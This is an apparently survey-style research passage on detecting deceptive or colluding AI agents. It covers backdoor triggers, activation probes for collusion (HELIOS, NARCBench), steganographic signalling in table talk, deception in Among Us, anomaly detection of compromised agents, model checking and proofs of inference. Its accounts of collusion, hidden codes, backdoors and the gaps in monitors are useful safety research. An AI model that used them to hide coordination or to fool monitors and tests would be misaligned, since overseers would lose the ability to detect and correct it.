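An observer may not need to find the trigger in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, before acting on the model's output. They define success through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class. In the pricing example, the function could be policy A.
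2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with a probability of one half. The defender sees the function's complete description and must decide which pair it has.

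A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method wins with at least that probability, even against an attacker who knows the method.

The random draw in step 2 is essential because attackers who chose the trigger themselves could easily insert an undetectable backdoor. For example, they could design the original and backdoored functions so that each looked equally likely to be the tampered one. Real attackers usually do choose their triggers, as in BackdooRL, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

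With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on ε and on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The best achievable confidence approaches certainty only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defence uses the suspected function to train replacements. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspected function, uses them to predict its output on the suspicious input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. Each sample must be small enough that it probably contains no tampered inputs, but large enough to give a good prediction. With samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs and enough repetitions, the defender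 wins with a probability of at least about

1 − 15 × ε × VC dimension.

Policy C's order code appears once in 10,000 rounds, so ε is 0.0001. If each round is an independent draw and the seller's possible pricing rules have a VC dimension of 10, each sample contains about 2,000 rounds and has an 82% chance of missing the code. Most of the predictions are then High, so the defender notices when C chooses Low, and wins the game at least 98.5% of the time. If the VC dimension were 1,000, the formula would guarantee nothing. Large neural networks are very flexible, so a backdoor would have to activate extremely rarely for this guarantee to apply to them.

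The general version of this defence also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. They also prove that none exists for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The second proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. Moving detection to the moment of use therefore helps with simple classes of functions, but it does not overcome the cryptographic objection in general.

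Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. An exception that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions. If a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely, at most 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf after 20 or more questions. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes an unusually long path, and doesn't need to run the tree on any other input to do so.

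Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that learns to cooperate when it sees signs of training and to misbehave otherwise. In such a system, the trigger is not chosen at random. Training replacements is also a less convincing defence, because the process that produced the misbehaviour might produce it again. The researchers see more promise in methods that, like the check on decision trees, examine how a model computes its output. They also think a naturally trained model could become hard to interpret without anyone deliberately obfuscating it. But the defender may then have the training data and a record of training, which might reveal the trigger even if the finished weights do not.

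## Reading the agents' internal activations

An observer with white-box access can look for a plan inside the model before the agent acts on it. If an agent is secretly coordinating with another, its activations presumably reflect this, because otherwise the coordination couldn't affect what it writes or does. The activations might therefore reveal a plan even when the agent's messages and actions look innocent.

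Rose and colleagues make this argument about secret collusion. Agents can hide signals in ordinary-looking text (steganography), and earlier studies found that rewording messages doesn't always remove the signals. The observer needs access to every agent's activations. Companies have this access for models they develop and for open-weight models. A regulator studying two rival sellers would probably need both firms to cooperate.

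Reading activations can still miss misbehaviour in unreached histories, because a network computes activations only for the input it receives. If policy C (the seller that undercuts after a rare order code) were a neural network, its activations might look ordinary until the code arrived. Policy B's threat might be easier to find if the network's activations already encoded its response to undercutting while prices were still high, but they need not.

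### Training an activation probe

Rose and colleagues train probes on agents whose roles they assigned themselves:

1. They run teams in which some agents have secret instructions to collude. They record each agent's activations at the end of its public responses, in five layers near the middle of the network.
2. They rescale each activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. For each layer, they fit a logistic regression, which gives every activation a weight so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluders and low for honest agents.
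4. They rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. They call the resulting list of weights, d, the "deception direction".

The probe's output for a new agent is the score

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where the z's are the agent's rescaled activations. If a layer had only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, an agent with activations of 1.5 and −0.5 would score 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. A layer of Qwen3-32B, one of the models in the study, has 5,120.

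The score measures how closely an agent's activations resemble those of the colluders in the training data. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't show what the agent is planning. A control probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents failed to do so. This suggests that the main probe responds to something connected with the colluding role, though that could be the instruction to collude rather than a decision to follow it.

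### Combining the scores of a team

An operator usually wants to know whether any agents are colluding, without knowing which ones or how many. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and eight can form 247. An agent's score that is too low to justify an alarm by itself may be suspicious if a teammate's score is similar.

Rose and colleagues call their framework for this problem HELIOS (Hidden-state Ensemble Lens for Identification Of Scheming). It describes agents that act one at a time and receive public and private information. A monitor has a sensor on each agent, which can be an activation probe or a program that reads messages, and combines the sensors' signals into one number.

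In this framework, a group colludes if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and all of them take a harmful action. The operator decides which actions are harmful, so nobody has to work out what the agents want. Observing another agent's past actions counts as communication, so two sellers that only watch each other's prices could count as colluding. Ideally, the definition would also require that the communication caused the actions. It omits this condition because checking it means rerunning the interaction with messages removed, which is not always possible.

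An ordinary likelihood ratio needs a fully specified guilty hypothesis, so for an unknown group Rose and colleagues use the generalised likelihood ratio:

Λ = [highest p(scores | group G colludes, θ₁), over all G and θ₁] / [highest p(scores | nobody colludes, θ₀), over all θ₀].

Here θ₁ and θ₀ stand for the other unknowns, such as how much collusion raises a score. The test compares the explanation with collusion that best fits the scores to the best-fitting explanation without it. It raises an alarm if the scores are sufficiently more probable under the explanation with collusion.

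Two simple rules follow if the scores are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. "Peak Suspicion" uses only the highest score. It is equivalent to the generalised test when collusion raises the score of one unknown agent and the honest mean μ is known. In that case

log Λ = (highest score − μ)² / 2σ²,

or zero if the highest score is below μ.

"Deception Split" is designed for two colluders in a team of four. It subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. This is equivalent to the generalised test when collusion raises both colluders' scores by the same unknown amount, and log Λ is then the square of the difference divided by 2σ². If the size of the group is also unknown, the operator can try each size k in a team of n. With D as the average of the k highest scores minus the average of the rest, the operator calculates

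log Λ = k(n − k)D² / 2nσ²

and keeps the largest result.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge that scores from agents in the same conversation will generally not be independent. The formulas therefore explain where the rules come from, but they don't guarantee a false alarm rate. The researchers compare the two rules with three others that have less theory behind them:

- "Asymmetry Probe" is a classifier that uses the variance, range and mean of the scores, together with Deception Split.
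- "Sorted Concatenation" arranges the agents' full sets of activations in order of their scores, compresses them to 50 numbers and trains a classifier on the result.
- "Activation Alignment" measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another and doesn't use the deception direction.

### An example with four agents

Suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Thresholds of 2.23 for Peak Suspicion and 2.39 for Deception Split then give each rule a false alarm rate of 5%. The table applies both rules to made-up scores from three teams.

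| Team | Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.8, 1.6, −0.9, −1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 (alarm) |
| Blue | 2.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.6 (alarm) | 1.3 |
| Green | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

In the red team, no agent stands out enough to trigger Peak Suspicion, but two agents are clearly separate from the others. For this pair, Deception Split has a log Λ of about 3.6, so the scores are about 38 times as probable under the best guilty explanation as under the best innocent one. A group of three fits less well, with a log Λ of 1.4. In the blue team, one agent has a very high score, which Deception Split dilutes by averaging it with an ordinary one.

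Neither rule flags the green team, whose members all have fairly high scores. Their average is 1.35, and an honest team would have an average that high only about 0.35% of the time. A rule based on the team average would therefore flag the green team, but it would miss the red team, whose average is 0.35.

A test is "uniformly most powerful" if no other test with the same false alarm rate has higher recall against any of the possible forms of collusion. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown group and think it likely that none exists. None exists in the example because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test against collusion by the first two agents uses only the sum of their scores, while the most powerful test against collusion by the last two uses only the sum of theirs.

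The same difficulty arises when combining scores across rounds. The operator should look for the highest score so far if agents collude rarely but produce a strong signal each time, and add up the scores if they collude in nearly every round but the signal is weak.

### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues train the probes in one environment and test them in others, using a benchmark called NARCBench (Neural Activation Reading for Collusion Benchmark). In its main tests, every team has four agents, and the researchers compare runs in which all four are honest with runs in which two are told to collude.

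The Core part contains 50 committee decisions from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee decides which of two patients will receive a liver, and two members secretly favour one patient because a major donor asked them to. The colluders agree on an approach in a private channel. All four members then discuss the case for three rounds and vote. To limit superficial clues, the researchers varied the agents' names, tone and options, and put the instruction to collude only in the colluders' system prompts, the standing instructions each agent receives. They kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as planned and their messages showed coordination.

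The Transfer part has 72 runs in six other kinds of work. Colluders hide a vulnerability during a code review or in a software release, promote a stock, bias a knowledge base, distort a research report or slant a news story. The researchers count attempts at collusion, whether or not they succeed.

In the Stego part, agents play 20 games of blackjack with collusion and 20 without. One colluder tracks whether the remaining cards favour the players and signals this through casual table talk to a partner, who then raises or lowers its bets. Each pair invents its own code. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out the next hand. The codes often worked badly. The correlation between the partner's bets and the card count averaged 0.42, and exceeded 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 games.

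The researchers trained a separate probe for each of four open-weight models, using only that model's Core runs. On new committee decisions, each model's probe had an AUROC of 1.00 with at least one rule. The table shows the AUROC on the other two parts, Transfer and then blackjack.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
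| Deception Split | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

Rose and colleagues emphasise that the best rule for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on blackjack. This is strong evidence that the activations differ, but it overstates what an operator could achieve. The researchers identified the best rules after seeing the results, while an operator has to choose a rule in advance, and every rule scored 0.77 or less on at least one model. GPT-OSS's Transfer figures also cover only three kinds of work, because it produced no usable collusion in the others.

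The Transfer figures are averages of separate results for each kind of work. An operator who wanted one threshold for every kind would also need scores that are comparable between kinds. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) repeated the test with the runs pooled, and the best rule for each released model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85. At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, recall was 17% to 23%. Each part had at most 36 innocent runs, so a 1% rate meant no false alarms at all. Rose and colleagues report a recall of 38% at the same rate for the best rule on Llama's Transfer runs. They suggest accumulating evidence over repeated interactions, but have not tested this on a large scale.

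In Qwen's software-release runs, Activation Alignment had an AUROC of 0.28, which means that honest teams usually had more suspicious scores than colluding ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.72, but an operator would not know in advance whether collusion would raise or lower the similarity between agents.

Larger teams also made detection harder outside blackjack. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the rules' AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 on Transfer, while all were above 0.99 on blackjack. Sorted Concatenation also did best on Transfer with larger colluding groups, with an AUROC of 0.74 when half the team colluded.

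### Judges that read only the transcript

For comparison, Rose and colleagues asked language models to judge the blackjack games from the table talk alone. The table shows how many games each judge flagged, out of 20 with collusion and 20 without. The last column converts these counts to an AUROC, treating each verdict as a score of 0 or 1.

| Judge and information provided | Collusion flagged | Honest games flagged | AUROC |
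|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no hints | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-32B, also given blackjack examples | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, given Core examples | 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no hints | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, also given blackjack examples | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given Core examples | 11 | 0 | 0.78 |

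In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Cullen calls the verdicts of the Claude judge without hints useless because it flagged every game. But the judging was perfect with blackjack examples, even though they used different codes. This shows that the table talk contained enough information to identify collusion, and that the other judges had trouble knowing what to look for.

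Rose and colleagues consider the judges with Core examples the fairest comparison, because the probes had also learned only from Core. In that comparison, the best probes did better than Claude, which caught 11 of the 20 colluding pairs. Probes also need much less computation than a large language model. But the two methods still use unequal information, since the colluders' activations depend on their secret instructions and private messages as well as on the table talk.

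### Collusion that nobody instructed

Operators mainly need to detect collusion they did not ask for. Rose and colleagues therefore applied their Core-trained probes in two environments where agents had no instructions to collude.

In the first, called Verdict, two Qwen3 agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so they can't send enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes accept the work anyway. By the researchers' count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of the 480 rounds across 48 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 examined the agents' justifications and later reflections, and found collusive reasoning stated in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

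A monitor that relied on agents stating their plans would have missed more than 99% of the cases. But the agents may have had no plan. An agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgement, and Rose and colleagues say that further analysis is needed to tell the difference. Their count also includes rounds in which only one agent misbehaved, although their definition of collusion requires at least two.

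The second environment imitates the July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Four agents, all running GPT-OSS-120b, work at the same time and can find a request for help on a shared message board. Posting a solution there counts as collusion. At least two agents read the request in 153 of the 1,152 runs, and only four agents posted a solution.

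| Rule | AUROC on Verdict | AUROC on the message board |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 | 0.55 |

On Verdict, only Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment, which use the agents' full sets of activations, gave a useful signal. The other three rules use only the deception scores and did no better than chance. This suggests that the direction learned from instructed colluders did not separate the cases here, while other parts of the activations did. Deception Split was also poorly suited to this setting because it relies on a contrast between colluders and honest teammates, which is absent in a team of two if both collude.

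Even the best result on Verdict would be weak in practice. If the scores for collusive and honest rounds followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 would catch about 22% of collusive rounds while falsely flagging 5% of honest ones. The rounds within each run are also related, so the 480 rounds provide less evidence than 480 independent ones would.

The message-board results are much less certain. With no more than four positive cases, chance alone would make the AUROC vary with a standard deviation of at least 0.14, so 0.74 is not clearly better than 0.5. Rose and colleagues had also trained the probe on Qwen3-32B, which has 5,120 activations per layer, and shortened it to fit the 2,880 of GPT-OSS-120b. There is no reason to expect a given position in one model to correspond to the same position in the other. They call these results exploratory.

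The researchers interpret the two tests together as evidence of partial transfer, and conclude that probes trained on instructed collusion may not fully capture uninstructed collusion. The Verdict result supports this modest conclusion, but doesn't show whether a probe trained on uninstructed collusion would do better. The researchers leave that question for future work.

### Deception in a game

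Games offer another way to study deception without ordering a model to lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the game Among Us, in which most players are Crewmates who complete tasks around a map. A minority are Impostors, who try to eliminate the Crewmates without being identified. Between rounds, all players discuss their suspicions and vote on whom to eject.

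In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) evaluated 18 language models playing a text version of this game. The prompts gave each player its role, the rules and its objective, but didn't tell Impostors to lie, so the players could choose when and how to deceive the others. The researchers considered this more realistic than tests that force a model into a situation or persona and make it lie under pressure.

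Their probes were trained on much simpler material, factual questions preceded by an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest model. *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception*, a post about the study, reports that these probes "generalize really well" to the game. This is better transfer than Rose and colleagues found on Verdict, but the tasks differ in that an Impostor's prompt assigns it a deceptive role, while nothing in Verdict assigns an agent the role of colluder.

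Role and deception are also hard to separate in this game because Crewmates rarely lie, so a probe that only detected Impostors could appear to detect lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) addresses this by labelling a player's role separately from whether its statement is false. Its data set contains 6,464 statements by players running on seven models. To obtain 1,616 lies by Crewmates, the researchers had to replay situations with an added instruction to assert a specific falsehood.

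Golechha and Garriga-Alonso examine each player's activations separately, so they don't test whether combining several players' scores would reveal coordination between Impostors.

### Comparing agents with normal activations

A probe like Rose and colleagues' needs examples of misbehaviour to learn from. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead look for departures from normal activations. Their detector, AcMAS, is designed for agents that an outsider has compromised through a misleading prompt, tool output or stored memory. These agents may then pass the false information on to their teammates.

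AcMAS records an agent's final-layer activations at the end of each response. It averages the activations from known normal runs, after scaling each set to the same length, to form a "prototype". For each new response, it then calculates

δ = 1 − cosine similarity between the agent's activations and the prototype.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions, and falls as their proportions diverge. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds 0.12. Building the prototype requires no examples of attacks, but Xu and colleagues needed some to choose the threshold, which they set using validation data to balance false alarms against missed attacks.

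The researchers tested five combinations of attacks and tasks. Two used misleading prompts that resembled ordinary questions, one used false tool outputs and two used false memories. They ran each test with agents acting in coordinated rounds and with agents acting whenever their next task was ready. The table compares AcMAS with G-Safeguard, an earlier detector trained on labelled examples of attacks and the pattern of messages between agents. The ranges in the table cover the five tests.

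| Detector and timing | Recall | False alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, coordinated rounds | 93–95% | 4–6% | 0.987–0.995 |
| AcMAS, independent timing | 92–94% | 5–7% | 0.976–0.988 |
| G-Safeguard, coordinated rounds | 78–82% | 20–26% | 0.906–0.943 |
| G-Safeguard, independent timing | 49–55% | 45–50% | 0.614–0.706 |

Independent timing affects G-Safeguard more because that method depends on the order of messages. G-Safeguard's recall and false alarm rate also varied more between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.3, compared with 0.04 or less for AcMAS. Xu and colleagues report that AcMAS's accuracy stayed above 97% across four models and in teams of 8 to 80 agents. But at a false alarm rate of 4%, a team of 80 honest agents would produce about three false alarms each time the detector checked them all.

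AcMAS can also try to restore a compromised agent by moving its activations towards the prototype and generating the response again. The fraction of the distance they move is (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), capped at 1, so the activations of an agent with a δ of 0.20 move about 35% of the way. This reduced the success rate of attacks from 85–91% to 2–5%, and teams produced a final output in at least 96% of runs. With G-Safeguard, which isolates suspected agents, that figure fell to 68% in a task where five specialised agents depended on one another.

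These results concern agents whose inputs an attacker has changed, which is a different problem from detecting agents that form a plan of their own. Like Kazari and colleagues' predictors, the prototype would also treat any collusion already present in the normal runs as normal. An unfamiliar but innocent task can cause errors too. When Xu and colleagues moved AcMAS to a new kind of task, its performance fell at first, then recovered after they rebuilt the prototype from 50 to 100 normal runs of that kind.

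In coordinated rounds, AcMAS keeps updating its prototype with activations from agents it has not flagged. An attacker might therefore shift the prototype by making many small changes. Xu and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because each change would have to escape detection, but they have not tested it.

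## Proving properties of a policy before it acts

An observer who relies on records, queries or activations can't rule out that the next input will be policy C's order code. Some researchers therefore want a proof, completed before the agent acts, that its policy has a stated property after every possible history. The developer then has to rule out the bad case, so the observer doesn't have to find it. Other researchers study what happens when owners disclose a policy, or publicly commit to it, so that those who deal with it can rely on what it will do.

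### Computing the chance of a forbidden event

Model checking can produce such a proof for a system with a limited number of states. For learned agents, it works as follows:

1. The observer describes the environment as a set of states, and gives the probability of each next state after each action.
2. The observer fixes the agents' trained policies. Starting from the initial state, a program asks the policies for their actions, adds only the states that can follow, and repeats this for every new state.
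3. The result is a Markov chain, a map of states in which only chance decides what happens next, because the policies have settled every choice.
4. The observer specifies a forbidden event, and the program solves a set of equations for the probability that the chain ever reaches it.

Take the rule that a seller never plays Low in the round after its rival's first Low. To check policy B, which retaliates forever, the program needs three states: the rival has never played Low, it played Low for the first time in the last round, or it first did so earlier. Suppose the rival plays Low at random in 1% of rounds. If x is the probability that B ever breaks the rule, then

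x = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × x.

In each round, the rival either plays Low, after which B is certain to break the rule, or leaves the situation unchanged. With no limit on the number of rounds, the probability x that B breaks the rule is 1. Over a contract of 100 rounds, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63%.

The table shows the probability that each policy ever breaks the rule under three models of the market.

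| Policy | Rival always plays High | Rival plays Low in 1% of rounds | Same rival, but no order code in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always High) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (retaliates forever) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C (undercuts after the order code) | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The middle model separates all three policies. The program works through every reachable state, so the observer doesn't have to guess which order code matters, as long as the model includes it. But if the observer assumes that the rival always plays High, B passes, just as it would in a record of play against that rival. The observer can avoid this by leaving the rival's price open and computing the highest probability that any rival could bring about, which is 1 for B. The observer has no similar remedy for an order code they didn't think to include.

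### Checking trained agents in games

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this method to agents that take turns. In each state, a small program looks up whose turn it is and gets an action from that agent's neural network, so the model checker can treat the whole group as a single agent. Gross writes the properties in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which P(F collision) is the probability that a collision ever occurs. PCTL can also express the order of events, which a total reward cannot.

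| Game | Question | Probability | Reachable states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Does agent 2 mark three given cells in a given order? | 1.0 | 18 | 0.5 s |
| Coin collection, three agents | Do agents collide? | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Slot-machine game, 100 agents | Does agent 1 lose? | 0 | 100 | 296 s |
| Pokémon, 5 hit points each | Does agent 1 win? | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Pokémon, 20 hit points each | Does agent 1 use its last healing potion? | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
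| Pokémon, full battle | Does agent 1 win? | No answer | Unknown | Over 24 hours |

Gross compared this method with building every state that any policy could reach. In the 20-point Pokémon game, building every state ran out of memory on a model with 31.5 million states. In the slot-machine game, it could handle at most 23 agents. However, the 100-agent version has only one possible next state at each step, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how complicated a game the method can handle. The full Pokémon battle has only two agents, but the method could not finish it in a day.

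The smaller model is also valid only for the exact policies that the observer checked. In the 5-point Pokémon game, 0.34 is agent 1's chance of winning against one opponent. If either agent trains further, or an unfamiliar agent replaces the opponent, the observer has to repeat the check.

Gross's method assumes that a policy that chooses at random always takes its most probable action, which can hide the misbehaviour the observer is looking for. A seller that plays Low 10% of the time after every history would look like one that always plays High, although it has a 99.5% chance of playing Low at least once in 50 rounds. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that keeps the randomness. It groups states, gives each transition a range of probabilities, and derives guarantees from those ranges.

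A model can also include an attacker. *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* (Gross, Schmidl and colleagues, 2023) checks cooperating agents, such as machines that share a manufacturing schedule, while an attacker distorts what each one observes. The resulting probabilities apply only to the attack in the model, so a different attack needs a new check.

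An earlier method restricts agents during training instead of checking them afterwards. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) considers three agents that collect flags in a building with security cameras. The game has about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for one agent. The researchers replace it with a much smaller abstract game of movements between areas such as rooms and halls. They use a model checker to find joint plans that meet their safety limits, such as keeping agent 1's chance of being caught below 15%.

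The agents then learn the details of a chosen plan in the original game. A program called a shield blocks any action that would depart from the plan and gives the agent a penalty of 1. El Mqirmi and colleagues prove that certain PCTL properties carry over from the abstract game to the original. For safety, they assume the worst camera angle at every crossing. Under that assumption, the camera between Hall A and Room A catches an agent 18% of the time, so agent 1 can't cross there even once. The guarantee still holds if the true risk is lower, but it may not if a camera catches agents more often than the researchers believed.

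### Who writes the property

A proof covers only the property as written. If policy B waited one extra round before retaliating, it would satisfy the rule in the pricing example and still deter undercutting. Policy A also satisfies the rule, although two sellers that follow A keep prices high. A competitive seller that always plays Low would break the rule. A better rule would limit both the seller's regret and the change in its price when the rival switches from High to Low.

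The developer knows the policy best but has a reason to choose a property that the policy already satisfies. A regulator has less reason to do so, but may not know which loopholes to close. It would therefore make sense for the regulator to write the property, the developer to supply the proof, and an independent party to check the model of the environment.

Some properties are also much easier to write down than others. El Mqirmi and colleagues can label a state "captured", and Gross can label one "collision", because these facts are visible in the game. Collusion and deception have no such label. Harrington's definition of collusion comes closest to providing one, because it describes a rule of reward and punishment that concerns only prices and what follows them.

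### Large neural networks and long histories

The method runs the network once per state and doesn't analyse its weights, so size is not the main obstacle to applying it to large language models. The networks in Gross's Pokémon game had four layers of 256 units, or roughly 200,000 weights, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. At one second per decision, a large language model could still supply its actions for 6,720 states in less than two hours.

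The number of possible histories is a bigger problem. Suppose a language model plays ten rounds of the High/Low game, reads all past prices as text and always gives its most probable reply. The rival's choices can produce only 1,023 histories across the ten rounds, so an auditor could check every one and prove how the model behaves for that prompt and that market. If the rival could also send a single message of 20 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages, too many to check.

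A proof would then have to cover large groups of histories at once, as El Mqirmi and colleagues do with areas of a building. It is not obvious how to group conversations so that a model behaves similarly within each group. One unusual phrase could be a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, and cryptographic backdoors show that someone can design a trigger that no efficient search will find.

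### Proving which model produced an output

Even a sound proof about one policy is of little use if the owner runs a different one. Cryptographic proofs of inference address this problem, where inference means running a trained model to produce an output. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r),

where y is the output, W the model's weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the provider did not choose. The provider first publishes a commitment to W, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights. It then attaches to each output a proof that the equation holds for the committed weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the person checking it learns nothing about the weights beyond this.

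Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the provider can prove such a large computation. The provider first writes the computation as equations between integers modulo a prime number. Multiplying by a weight matrix produces long sums, and a protocol called sumcheck can check a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge that a false claim is very unlikely to pass. For functions such as exponentials, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table fixed beforehand.

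These proofs now cover much larger models. The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected for zkLLM and DeepProve with reported results for two systems from 2026, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve. The tests used different hardware, precision and security levels, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 2.9 |
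| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 110 |

FlashProve benefits from a model that uses only about 17 billion parameters for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on a 24-thread processor. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves.

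An operator could save money by committing to all of its outputs and then proving a random 1% of them. At FlashProve's rates, this would add 72% to 94% to the GPU cost of serving. This sampling would probably expose an operator that regularly substitutes a cheaper model. But if the operator substituted a different model for a single decision, the sample would have only a 1% chance of including that decision.

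Of the two new systems, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and requires deterministic output, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. Solberg adds that, by default, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token. Sable proves whole replies, with up to 16,384 tokens in total, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

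Both systems prove computations by an integer version of the model, whereas companies usually serve models with floating-point arithmetic. On a standard set of texts, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 gave the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. The operator would therefore have to serve the integer version, and evaluators would have to test it too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes to prove ordinary floating-point responses by checking random samples of the computation. But at the default settings, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that replaces just under half of the tokens in a response. This may be acceptable for detecting a cheaper model, but a seller can change a price by replacing only a token or two.

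None of these proofs shows that a model is safe. If policy C's owner commits to its weights, the proof for the round in which C undercuts its rival is as valid as any other, but it shows only that C chose Low after receiving the order code. The proofs are useful because they connect an evaluation to later use. An evaluator can confirm that the public receives the model it tested, and a regulator can require firms to serve only approved models. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would still pass both checks.

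Cryptography can also let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights. Xia and colleagues describe proofs that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. One such system is *zkLLMPoT* (2026). Its estimated proving time for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens is 131 seconds, based on adding up the timings of separate operations on synthetic data. Such a proof prevents the owner from faking the answers, but the auditor still learns nothing about how the model behaves on other inputs.

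### Programs that read one another

Disclosure can also let agents examine each other's policies before they act. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Tennenholtz's 2004 definition, in which two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program.

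Suppose two sellers play a single round of the High/Low game, and both submit the program "play High if the other program is identical to this one, and Low otherwise". Both play High and earn 3. If one seller submits anything else, the other plays Low, so the first earns at most 1. Ordinary sellers would both play Low in a single round. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this example back to 1984. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), Tennenholtz showed more generally that program equilibria can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, which is 1 in the High/Low game.

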